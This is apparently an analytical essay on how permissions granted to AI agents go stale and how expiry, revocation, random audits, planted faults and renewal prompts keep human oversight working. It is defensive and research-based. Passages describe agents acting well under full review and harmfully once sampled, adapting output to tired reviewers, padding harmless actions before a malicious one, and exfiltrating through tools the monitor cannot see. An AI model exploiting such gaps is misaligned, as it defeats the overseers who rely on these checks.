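Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list six kinds of change that can make a permission stale:

- the agent's model, instructions or memory;
- its tools and the access they have;
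- the helper agents to which it passes work;
- the stage of the task;
- outside content that has become part of its memory or plans;
- the safeguards around it, such as the sandbox or the approval policy.

A move to a new stage of the task is the easiest change to overlook. When an agent goes from testing code to pushing it to a shared server, its model and tools may stay the same, but a mistake now affects other people.

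Some designs already detect one of these changes. Ding and colleagues describe a system that ties each permission to a signed, versioned description of the tool and cancels the permission if someone redefines the tool. This stops a supplier from quietly replacing a harmless tool with a dangerous one. It would not help with the developer's tests, because the project's files have changed but npm has not. Zhang and Zhang add that the remote service behind a tool can change while the tool's description stays the same.

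The software could instead cancel a permission whenever anything changed. That would catch the new database tests, but as Zhang and Zhang point out, it would also reject many harmless changes. A coding agent edits the project all day, so permission for `npm test *` might last only a few hours. Cancelling every rule when a new model is released is more practical, but the developer would then face up to 40 questions each time.

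### Withdrawing a permission by hand

Expiry works even if the user never notices a problem. A user who does notice one needs to be able to withdraw the permission at once. Of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two of the six, IsolateGPT and MiniScope, allow this only between sessions, which is little help to a user who sees an agent misbehave during a long session.

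Two other systems learn from the user's answers and offer no way to undo what they learned. Undoing a mistaken approval is harder in a learned approver than deleting an allow rule, because the approval may have changed many weights. A learned approver therefore needs a dedicated control, such as Hedwig's command for withdrawing trust from a topic.

The count may slightly overstate the problem because five of the 21 systems predict a policy from context, such as the user's current request. A policy made for one task leaves less to revoke later.

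Commercial agents did better. Michael and Roesner tested five of them in late May and early June 2026, using new accounts and clean environments. They granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account or a folder, and gave the agent tasks that needed them. Then they revoked the permission and repeated the tasks to check that the agent could no longer do them. Most of the products let users change permissions over time.

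Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, she could not withdraw that access within the app. New sessions started without the access, but older sessions still had it when she reopened them, although an on-screen warning suggested otherwise. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

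Products change quickly, so Cowork may work differently now. In the same tests, ChatGPT's chat mode offered no way to approve actions in advance, but OpenAI's help page describes an "allow always" choice for some accounts. Other products have the problem too. Michael and Roesner cite a survey of 18 web agents by Evie Zhang and Ge Wang that found missing or deceptive options for revoking permission.

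Withdrawing a permission also has no effect until the software next checks it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call as it is made instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. Codex loads its saved rules at startup, so a user who deletes a rule from the file while an agent is running may need to restart the agent for the deletion to take effect.

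### Much research on granting, little on ageing out

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that store information between tasks. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning what entitles a stored item to influence an action. The survey found methods for granting and checking permission, but almost none for revoking it while the agent runs, letting it expire, or auditing whether it was still current when the agent acted.

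Ding and colleagues describe their result as a map of the 435 works they selected, not a census. However, they ran 15 extra rounds of searches targeting topics such as authority and recovery. These enlarged the collection more than fourfold, but the share of work on governance rose only from about a sixth to a third. The gap in governance work is therefore unlikely to be due only to where they searched.

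One exception is when an agent creates a helper agent. The helper's authority expires within a fixed period if the parent agent stops sending a regular signal, so the helper can't keep working indefinitely after the person who started the parent shuts the parent down.

The survey also describes ways a permission can persist after the user withdraws it. Restoring an agent from a saved copy can bring back a permission the user revoked after the copy was made, much as reopening an old Cowork session did. Permission can also build up in an agent's memory, outside any list of rules. In one example, a shopper's preference for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to skip confirmation before a purchase. Deleting an allow rule would leave that memory in place.

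### Earned authority under a fixed ceiling

Zhang and Zhang propose a way to let permissions grow without letting them grow indefinitely. When the user grants a permission, she sets a ceiling, which is the full set of effects that the agent may ever have under that grant. The agent starts with some or all of these. As it works, the system can activate more of them or fewer:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling,

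where ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. The system can reduce permissions at any time, but needs evidence to expand them, such as passing tests or a low error rate. No evidence from the agent's work can raise the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user can do that.

For instance, the developer might set a ceiling that covers editing the project, running its tests and pushing code to a trial branch. The agent starts with permission for only the first two. After twenty tasks without a failed test, the system also lets it push to the branch. The agent still has to ask her for a new grant before publishing to customers, however many tasks it has completed without a failure.

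The grant also lists the kinds of change that don't suspend it. If the agent gets a network tool and the list doesn't include new tools, the system suspends the whole grant, even if the agent's next action would be well below the ceiling.

The ceiling is fixed because the agent often produces the evidence for promotion itself. For example, an agent that writes its own tests can make them pass. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can generate all the evidence required for promotion, the ceiling is the only guaranteed limit, however few permissions are currently active. A dangerous action stays unavailable for longer only if activating it requires something the agent can't supply, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation.

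Without some form of expiry, permissions in this design would also accumulate, because evidence builds up and nothing forces the system to deactivate any of them. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. The system can drop it without asking the user, but the agent can earn it back in the same way as before.

The support for the design is mathematical. Zhang and Zhang prove that changes in the agent can't take its effects beyond what the user granted, provided that:

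- a monitor checks every protected action;
- no action does more than the monitor's check covers;
- helper agents never get more authority than their parent;
- the agent can't alter the monitor.

The paper does not test the design on a working agent, and it shows how the design can fail. Suppose the software around the agent loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs the tests, and the results go to an outside server. The monitor approves this every time because the information it receives shows only that the agent is running local tests.

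The proof is also limited to single effects. Reading a secret and sending a message may each be below the ceiling, but together they can leak the secret.

The ceiling still helps with the loop of careless approvals. However many times the developer says yes without reading, her answers can only activate permissions within the outer limit she has already accepted. Claude Code's deny rules give some of this protection, but someone has to think of each danger in advance, whereas a ceiling excludes everything it doesn't mention. Choosing a ceiling is difficult, however. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for it, and a user who would allow any Python command today would probably set a ceiling that does the same.

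### What renewal costs

If every rule has the same lifetime and the user renews each one,

renewal questions per day = number of rules ÷ lifetime in days.

If each of the developer's 40 rules expired after 30 days, she would answer about 1.3 renewal questions a day (40 ÷ 30). With a seven-day limit, she would answer about 5.7. At ten seconds each, the questions would take 13 seconds a day with the longer limit and just under a minute with the shorter one. That is little time, given that the `npm test *` rule alone saves her thirty prompts.

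The real number could be lower if an expired rule prompts a question only when the agent next needs it. If the agent uses only 25 of the 40 rules in a typical month, a 30-day limit brings about 0.8 questions a day. Narrower rules would raise the number, to as many as 4.7 a day if she replaced her 40 rules with three and a half times as many. The questions may also arrive in clusters, since 15 rules saved while setting up a project will all expire together. And if a rule expires during an overnight task, the agent may wait until morning for an answer that takes ten seconds to give.

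In return, a stale rule lasts for less time. Let L be the lifetime in days and c the chance that the user notices a stale rule when the software asks about it. A rule that goes stale at a random moment waits L/2 days on average for the next question, and then another L days each time she renews it by mistake:

average days stale = L/2 + L(1 − c)/c.

| Lifetime | Questions a day | Days stale if she always notices | Days stale if she notices 13.6% of the time |
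|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5.7 | 3.5 | 48 |
| 30 days | 1.3 | 15 | 206 |
| 90 days | 0.4 | 45 | 617 |

The last column uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. Renewal questions might get more attention than those commands did, because they are rarer. But the formula treats each renewal as an independent chance for her to notice, and someone who renews a rule by reflex once may do so every time.

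Shortening a rule's lifetime helps only if the extra questions don't wear down her attention too much. With a 30-day limit, a stale rule lasts 15 days on average if she always notices it when asked to renew it. With a seven-day limit, she answers more than four times as many questions, yet a stale rule lasts longer than 15 days on average if her chance of noticing it each time falls below about 38%.

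## Random checks on actions that run without asking

In a sampling audit, the software randomly picks some of the actions that a standing permission would let through, and a person reviews them. If the developer sets the rate at 5%, she reviews one or two of the agent's thirty daily runs of `npm test`, and the rest still run without a prompt. A renewal question, by contrast, covers a whole rule and arrives on a fixed date, whatever the agent has been doing.

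### Why the choice has to be random

In the earlier example, Hedwig runs 900 actions silently, and the developer would have refused 45 of them. If the developer audits one in twenty of the silent actions at random and judges each correctly, she will find 2.25 of the 45 on average. Every silent action has the same chance of selection, so she can estimate the total by multiplying the number she finds by 20. On average, that estimate is 2.25 × 20 = 45.

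A random audit also gives every kind of action some chance of getting an answer, which statistical corrections require. One audit can still mislead her, since there is about a 10% chance that it includes none of the 45 (0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.10).

She might find more problems per hour by reviewing only actions that look suspicious, such as deletions. But she couldn't then estimate the total number of problems, and she would learn nothing about uploads. A reasonable compromise is to sample different actions at different rates. The software could select 1% of test runs and 50% of commands that contact an outside server, then count each problem found in a test run as 100 and each one found in a server command as two. Higher rates also help with rules that the agent seldom uses. At a flat 5%, the first audit of a publishing rule used once a month would take 20 months on average.

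The program around the agent should draw the sample, because an agent that picked its own examples could leave out its mistakes. The reviewer also needs the record of what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing agents' summaries with the raw action logs to find where they differ.

### Before the action or after it

If the audit comes before the action, the program holds the selected command and shows a prompt. The developer can refuse the command before it does any harm, but the agent has to wait for her answer, possibly overnight. If the audit comes afterwards, the command runs as usual and joins a queue that the developer reads when she has time. She can then see things the prompt couldn't have shown her, such as which files `python3 setup.py` changed, but it is too late to prevent any harm.

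Even a perfect reviewer who checks 5% of actions before they run directly prevents only 5% of the harm. Most of the benefit has to come from what she does after finding a fault, such as narrowing the rule and looking through the other actions it allowed.

Audits of doctors' bills work similarly. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) studied a large programme that checked for unnecessary spending in Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Every dollar spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that providers stopped giving, not from money the government reclaimed, and Shi found no evidence that patients' health suffered. But those providers knew about the monitoring and could change their behaviour. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last audit can't be deterred, so the software or the user has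 to change the agent's permissions.

Relying on later checks can also be expensive. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026) gives the example of skin substitutes, a type of wound dressing. Traditional Medicare, which rarely reviews treatment in advance, spent about $250 million on them in 2019 and more than $10 billion in 2024. Private Medicare plans that restricted them through review spent about 93% less on clinically similar patients.

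### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the developer audits n actions and finds nothing wrong. If the true fault rate is p and she recognises every fault, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean audits, she can say that the fault rate is probably below 3%, and after 300, below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 clean audits. If her agent takes 200 silent actions a day and she audits 5% of them, the 3,000 audits take 300 working days.

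The bound is weaker if the reviewer misses faults. If she catches a fraction c of them, she finds faults at a rate of p × c, so the bound becomes 3/(nc). After 300 clean audits, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1.1% for a reviewer who catches 90% of faults and about 7.4% for one who catches 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

### How long a fault stays hidden

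A sampling audit catches a fault only if the agent makes one, the software selects that action, and the reviewer recognises the problem. If f is the audited share, these happen together with probability p × f × c for each action, so

average number of actions until the first catch = 1/(p × f × c).

Let one silent action in 1,000 be faulty.

| Audited share | Catch rate | Actions until the first catch | Working days at 200 actions a day |
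|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | About 22,000 | 111 |
| 5% | 13.6% | About 147,000 | 735 |
| 33% | 13.6% | About 22,000 | 111 |

The careful reviewer spends less than two minutes a day on ten audits of ten seconds each. The inattentive reviewer would have to review 66 actions a day to find the first fault as quickly.

These are averages, and the actual time to the first catch varies widely by chance. Even with the careful reviewer, there is a 37% chance that it takes longer than average and a 5% chance that it takes more than three times the average.

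On average, the first fault the reviewer catches is the agent's 22nd if she catches 90% of the faults in the actions she checks, and its 147th if she catches 13.6%.

### Dodge's plan for a production line

Checking a fixed 5% of actions is too much for a rule that has worked for a year and too little for one that has just allowed a mistake. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a way to adjust the rate for factories that produce a continuous stream of items. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes it, the inspector checks every item until i in a row pass, then checks only a sampled fraction f. As soon as a sampled item is defective, full inspection starts again.

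An agent's software could apply this plan to each rule. With i = 20 and f = 5%, it would ask about every run of `npm test` until the developer had approved 20 in a row, which would take less than a day, and then ask about one run in twenty. If she refused one, it would ask about every run again until she had approved another 20 in a row. Her refusals would narrow the permission automatically, which they don't do in today's products.

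If the fault rate is steady, the long-run share of actions that she inspects is

share inspected = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ].

For a reviewer who misses faults, p × c replaces p, because the software learns only about the faults she refuses.

| Faulty actions | Share inspected if she catches every fault | Share inspected if she catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
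| 5% | 13% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 82% | 8.4% |

The plan works very well when the rule is bad and the reviewer is good. If a fifth of the actions under a rule are unwanted, she takes an average of 429 prompts to give 20 approvals in a row, so the software rarely relaxes its checks. She stops about 164 of the 200 unwanted actions in every 1,000.

The inattentive reviewer reaches 20 approvals in a row after an average of 27 prompts. The software treats her approvals as a clean record and shows her 8% of the actions, and she stops about two of the 200. Dodge's plan therefore makes a reviewer's carelessness more harmful, because she misses most of the faults she is shown and is also shown far fewer actions. Rare faults also barely raise the inspection rate, and at one fault in 1,000 actions, even the perfect reviewer inspects only slightly more than the minimum.

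Dodge assumed that the fault rate stays steady. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the average share of faulty items that get through if the rate changes, although the limit can be much higher. With these settings, perfect inspection and a steady fault rate, at most about 7% of all actions are faulty ones that run. But if the agent behaves perfectly while the developer is checking everything and does only harm once she switches to random checks, then after 20 good actions, an average of 19 harmful ones run before the software selects one and she stops it, so 19 out of every 40 actions are harmful ones that run.

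An agent could produce a milder version of this pattern without intending to deceive. Its first twenty commands in a project may only read files and run tests, while later ones change a shared server.

### How Texas lets doctors earn an exemption

Doctors in the United States have a problem much like the developer's. Health insurers won't pay for many treatments unless the doctor asks first, which is called prior authorisation. In 2021, Texas passed a "gold card" law that exempts doctors from asking if the insurer nearly always approves their requests. The law combines this earned permission with a random check. The Texas Legislature's *Relating to health benefit plan preauthorization requirements for certain health care services* amended it from September 2025.

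A doctor now earns an exemption from an insurer for a particular service if, over a year, she provided the service at least five times and the insurer approved, or would have approved, at least 90% of her requests for it. She doesn't have to apply. The insurer must evaluate her record every year until she qualifies, and after that it may leave the exemption in place without ever reviewing it.

To end the exemption, the insurer has to draw a random sample of 5 to 20 of her claims. A Texas doctor in the same or a similar specialty must then find that fewer than 90% met the insurer's criteria for medical necessity. The insurer must send her the sample with at least 25 days' notice. She can appeal to an independent reviewer at the insurer's expense, and she keeps the exemption until the appeal is over.

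| | Original law | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Period evaluated | Six months | One year |
| Requests counted | Those for plans that the law covers | Those for all plans from the insurer and its affiliates |
| When an exemption can end | January or June | January only |
| Independent review if the insurer denies an exemption | Not provided | Available |

The amendment makes exemptions slower to end. In an example from the Texas Department of Insurance's *FAQ on preauthorization exemptions*, an insurer can't withdraw an exemption until January 2027, although the period it was based on ended on 30 June 2025. NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), a draft from the association of US state insurance regulators, warns that such limits can delay action when concerns arise. The delay protects doctors from an insurer that wants to save money. An agent doesn't need that protection,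 so software can suspend a rule on the day an audit finds a fault.

The permitted samples are also small. With five claims, one failure lowers the result to 80% and ends the exemption. With 20 claims, it takes three failures to end it.

| Share of the doctor's claims that meet the criteria | Chance of losing the exemption, 5 claims | Chance of losing it, 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 8% |
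| 80% | 67% | 79% |

The larger sample is better in both cases, but a doctor who falls well short of the standard still has about a one in five chance of passing. The standard also allows one bad claim in ten, which would be far too high an error rate for an agent that can delete files.

### Few exemptions and little evidence about results

Very few doctors have benefited. Bowden (2023) presented the insurance department's survey of the first round in *Texas’ “Goldcarding” law*. Only 4% of providers had made enough requests to be evaluated for at least one service, and 3% received an exemption. Among those with enough requests, 74% qualified, so most doctors missed out because they made too few requests rather than because of their records. To be evaluated for a service, a doctor needed five requests for it to the same insurer within six months, and insurers required authorisation for 3,000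 distinct services.

Narrow allow rules for agents would have the same problem, because the narrower a rule is, the more slowly evidence about it accumulates. Under Dodge's plan, a rule that the agent uses once a month would take at least 20 months to qualify for lighter inspection.

In 2025, Texas enacted two of the changes Bowden listed as ways to increase the law's effect: a longer evaluation period and combined data from affiliated insurers. It isn't yet clear how much they have helped. AcademyHealth reported in August 2026 that 3% of Texas providers had qualified after three years, but the 2023 survey gave the same figure, and the report may be repeating it. In MDedge's *State-Mandated ‘Gold Card’ Programs to Ease Prior Authorization Burdens Offer Little Relief*, a representative of the Texas Medical Association calls the law's impact "underwhelming". The 2025 amendment requires insurers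 to report each year how many exemptions they grant, deny and withdraw, and the Texas Department of Insurance has proposed detailed rules for those reports.

According to AcademyHealth, no study has measured how gold cards affect spending or patients' health. There is some evidence on whether doctors behave differently when nobody is checking. Blue Cross VT (2024), a health insurer in Vermont, told state legislators about a pilot that exempted some providers from authorisation for advanced scans. On average, the exempt providers ordered more scans than before, and more than other providers. The changes ranged from a 600% increase to a 90% decrease.

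The insurer was arguing against parts of a bill to restrict prior authorisation, and it didn't show that the extra scans were unnecessary. Still, the pilot illustrates a weakness in any earned exemption. A doctor's good record from when she had to justify each request may not predict what she will do once she no longer has to.

Most insurers that use gold cards voluntarily seem to keep reviewing the providers they exempt. In AHIP's *Effective Gold Carding Programs are Based on Evidence and Value for Patients* (2022), a survey of 26 insurers by their trade association, 80% said they do so periodically, and most of those do so at least once a year. Half of the insurers that had dropped gold cards cited worse care, but that may be only two of four insurers, because the published percentages for this group are 25%, 50% and 75%.

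Texas also has the advantage that the specialist who reviews the sample didn't provide the treatment. A developer working alone audits an agent whose work she wants finished, under rules she approved herself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval, which a company can do but a person with a hobby project can't.

### Planting faults to test the reviewer

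All of these calculations depend on the catch rate, which an ordinary audit can't measure because nobody knows how many faults the reviewer missed. Airports deal with this problem by planting faults. Their X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener reports it, and then reveal that it was a test. Anthropic's experiment with testers used the same idea.

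Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and recommend them for people who oversee agents. If a reviewer misses one, her employer could give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. Planted errors also work in audits after the fact, as false entries in the queue.

A few planted commands are enough to identify a very poor reviewer. With five, someone who catches 90% has a 99% chance of spotting at least three, while someone who catches 13.6% has only a 2% chance. Finer distinctions require more, since a reviewer who catches 15 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%.

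The developer can also use the test results to correct the audit's estimate of the fault rate. Suppose she finds two faults in 300 audited actions, an apparent rate of 0.7%. The better estimate is 0.9% if the tests show that she catches three quarters of faults, and 4.9% if they show that she catches 13.6%.

Planting commands might also improve her attention. If she sees one real danger a week, two planted commands a day would give her ten more chances to find something. Bursts of frequent targets improved detection in the visual search experiments, but also increased false alarms.

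The program must block a planted command even if the reviewer approves it. The learned approver's training data must exclude her answers to planted commands, because the agent never proposed those actions. If the planted commands are more blatant than real ones, her catch rate will look too high. She may also start to assume that any alarming command is a test and worry less about approving it.

### Signs that a reviewer has stopped looking

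Companies can also look for fading attention in the records they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest three measures:

- **Time.** Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.
- **Disagreement.** The reviewer rejects the agent's proposals less often as time passes or as the work gets harder.
- **Questions.** The reviewer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

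Another proposed check is whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight.

Each measure has an innocent explanation, since people get faster with practice and a better agent gives them less to reject. Comparisons within one type of request are more informative. Two seconds is enough to review `npm test`, but if the developer also spends two seconds on a new script that contacts an outside server, she probably hasn't read it.

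Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a reviewer whose employer expects ten seconds per request can wait that long without reading it. Planted faults are harder to game because the reviewer has to find them.

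Singapore's regulator, IMDA, advises organisations that deploy AI agents to audit human oversight regularly to see whether it remains effective, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. It also advises them to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. This guidance is in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which appeared in January 2026 and was updated on 20 May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

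A summary by LatticeFlow AI suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they override the agent, since a low override rate may mean rubber-stamping. Both are easy to collect, but neither measures how many harmful requests a reviewer misses. To measure that, an organisation would have to plant harmful requests itself.

### Rare harm that nobody can undo

Sampling works best for faults that are frequent and repairable. On average, 1/(f × c) faults occur up to and including the first one caught, where f is the fraction of actions audited and c is the chance that the reviewer recognizes a fault. With a 5% audit and a reviewer who recognizes 90% of faults, that is about 22 faults, whether the agent deletes the wrong folder once a week or leaks a customer database once a decade. That many deleted folders may be acceptable if there are backups, but even one database leak is too many,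 and the audit has only a 4.5% chance of catching the first. The same reviewer would have to check every action before it runs to have a 90% chance of stopping that leak.

A clean audit record also provides little reassurance, because showing that the risk is below one in a million per action would take about three million clean audits.

Checking single actions can also miss harm that takes more than one step, such as a leak in which the agent reads a secret in one step and sends it in another. If the software selects 5% of actions independently, it selects both steps only 0.25% of the time. Auditing 5% of whole tasks would show the reviewer both steps 5% of the time, though she would have more to read in each audit.

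Products can make some of these actions reversible. If the agent's deletions go to a holding folder for 30 days, an audit during that time can still save the files. But no one can retrieve a password that the agent has sent to an outside server, so the program has to block such transfers or check each one before it happens.

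## Asking the user to confirm a rule again

When a rule expires or an audit finds a fault, the software can ask the developer whether the rule should continue. This question is another permission prompt, so she may approve it by habit. A habitual yes does more damage here than at an ordinary prompt because it covers everything the rule will allow until the next confirmation. It also gives a stale rule a recent date, so anyone who checks the list later will think she reconsidered it recently.

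Designers have to decide when to ask the user to confirm a rule again, what to show, and what happens if the user doesn't answer. They also need the user to make a decision when answering, and an experiment from August 2026 suggests that people often answer without making one.

### People who write rules mostly choose "ask"

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment by Ting Yan with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The user's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a budget, buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

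One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and passing ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and actions outside these categories ran automatically.

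| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model review, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked overreach at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between rules and model review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model never blocked anything, so the 53.9% also counts only overreach that people blocked.

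The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules prompted them to review 199 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 overreach actions ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

So the rules themselves did little harm. If the rule writers had refused those 199 prompts as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of all the overreach. Haste doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the rule writers spent about nine seconds on each prompt. It also doesn't seem to arise because people who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, leaving more willing people to answer them, since the 39.6% includes the actions that "never" rules blocked.

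Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group because it was smaller. So 19 of that group's 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the original 94 participants, the 16 with rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the result doesn't depend on the extra recruits. But if people were equally likely to be assigned to each design, a group of 16 or fewer would occur by chance less than once in a thousand studies. Perhaps more people gave up when they had to write rules, and those who stayed may have been different.

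### Why the rules didn't bind

Participants had to write general rules without knowing which actions they would cover. A "never" rule for sending information would have stopped the assistant from replying to a dinner invitation, which the user had asked it to do, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because every action involving private information was overreach, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category and only ten chose "never".

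People didn't always stick to their earlier preferences either. Before the simulated day, participants had said how the assistant should handle similar actions. The rule writers later saw 56 overreach prompts for the kinds of actions they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details.

Yan's experiment can't show why people with rules approved more than people without them. They may have assumed that setting up rules had made them safer, and so any request that reached them had already passed some check. People reported feeling similarly in control under all three designs.

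A renewal screen that offers "continue", "ask each time" and "remove" may well produce the same result. The developer picks "ask each time", feels that she has been careful, and then approves the actions one by one. Yan suggests first showing people which actions would need their approval again if they chose "ask each time", and later using their repeated answers to propose a narrower rule for them to confirm. For example, the developer could allow file uploads only to the one server she still uses, instead of renewing the broader permission.

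### How many questions a reviewer can absorb

The simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives one way to think about how often to ask. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, C, and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, her catch rate is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

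The simulation uses 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The paper's author labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A language model scores each action for risk. The software shows the reviewer the actions that score above a chosen threshold and runs the rest automatically.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to show her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
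|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaks below full review because the software can partly separate safe actions from dangerous ones, and leaving out safe actions keeps the reviewer less tired. If the software picked actions at random, showing the reviewer more of them would always catch more dangerous ones, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one in five, while an action that nobody sees always runs. The model therefore supports asking fewer questions only when the software can partly tell which actions are dangerous.

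None of this is evidence about real people, because the paper assumes the shape of the fatigue curve and a reviewer who makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers from fatigue. Real reviewers make mistakes from the start, and Vance and colleagues found that people's attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

Still, the model shows why the timing of renewals could matter. Suppose the developer has a capacity of 25 and has already answered 25 prompts today. If 15 rules that she saved while setting up a project expire together, her catch rate for the next request falls from 100% to 70%. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by putting many harmless actions before a malicious one. In the simulation, an attack with 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of success when the software showed the reviewer 88% of routine actions. When it showed her only 26%, the attack didn't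 start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### Choosing a moment within a task

In the capacity model, every moment is equally good for a question. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead look for the best points to ask during a multi-step task. They watched eight people supervise agents and noticed a common routine. People checked the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

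Frequent checks take time, but when checks are rare, mistakes take longer to find and more work has to be repeated. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The researchers' software works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one five-step example, it asks the user to check after the second and third steps, then lets the agent take two fairly reliable steps before the final check.

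The researchers tested this with 48 people on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. The chosen checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%) compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time because there was less to review.

Nearly all of the benefit came when the agent made a mistake early. The checkpoints cut the time by about 29% in those cases and by 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it came late.

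These results concern time, not safety. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look carefully, but most renewal questions will be about rules that are still fine. The study also didn't compare the chosen checkpoints with other ways of checking partway through. Its clearest lesson for permissions is that an early check is more useful than a late one. The system could ask the user to renew a new rule after a few days and then at longer intervals, as long as nothing the rule covers has changed.

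Users' wishes are an unreliable guide to how often an agent should ask for confirmation. Many participants considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. Zhou and colleagues also suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

### Apple's repeated question about screen recording

Apple tried regular renewal in macOS Sequoia, its 2024 Mac operating system. Early test versions prompted users every week to confirm each app's permission to record the screen. According to Engadget's *macOS Sequoia may require weekly permissions for screen recording apps*, users seemed unable to grant permission permanently, and developers confirmed that Apple intended this. Heise's *Screen recording warning* describes how Apple changed the interval to a month after complaints.

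Apple soon relaxed the policy again. It wrote in the release notes for macOS 15.1 that people would see fewer dialogs if they regularly used apps whose risks they had already accepted. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) covered the change in early October, while 15.1 was still in testing.

In *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone who used six trusted recording apps asked for an "always allow" option, even though answering six prompts a week at ten seconds each takes only a minute. A developer who renews 40 allow rules every 30 days would answer about nine prompts a week, so she might object just as strongly.

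People were probably objecting to being asked again when their answer hadn't changed. TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* argued that even monthly prompts were unnecessary and bad for security. That criticism is right if the prompts train people to click through without reading. Apple would have to count how often people used the prompts to withdraw a permission they had forgotten or never meant to give to know whether the prompts were worthwhile.

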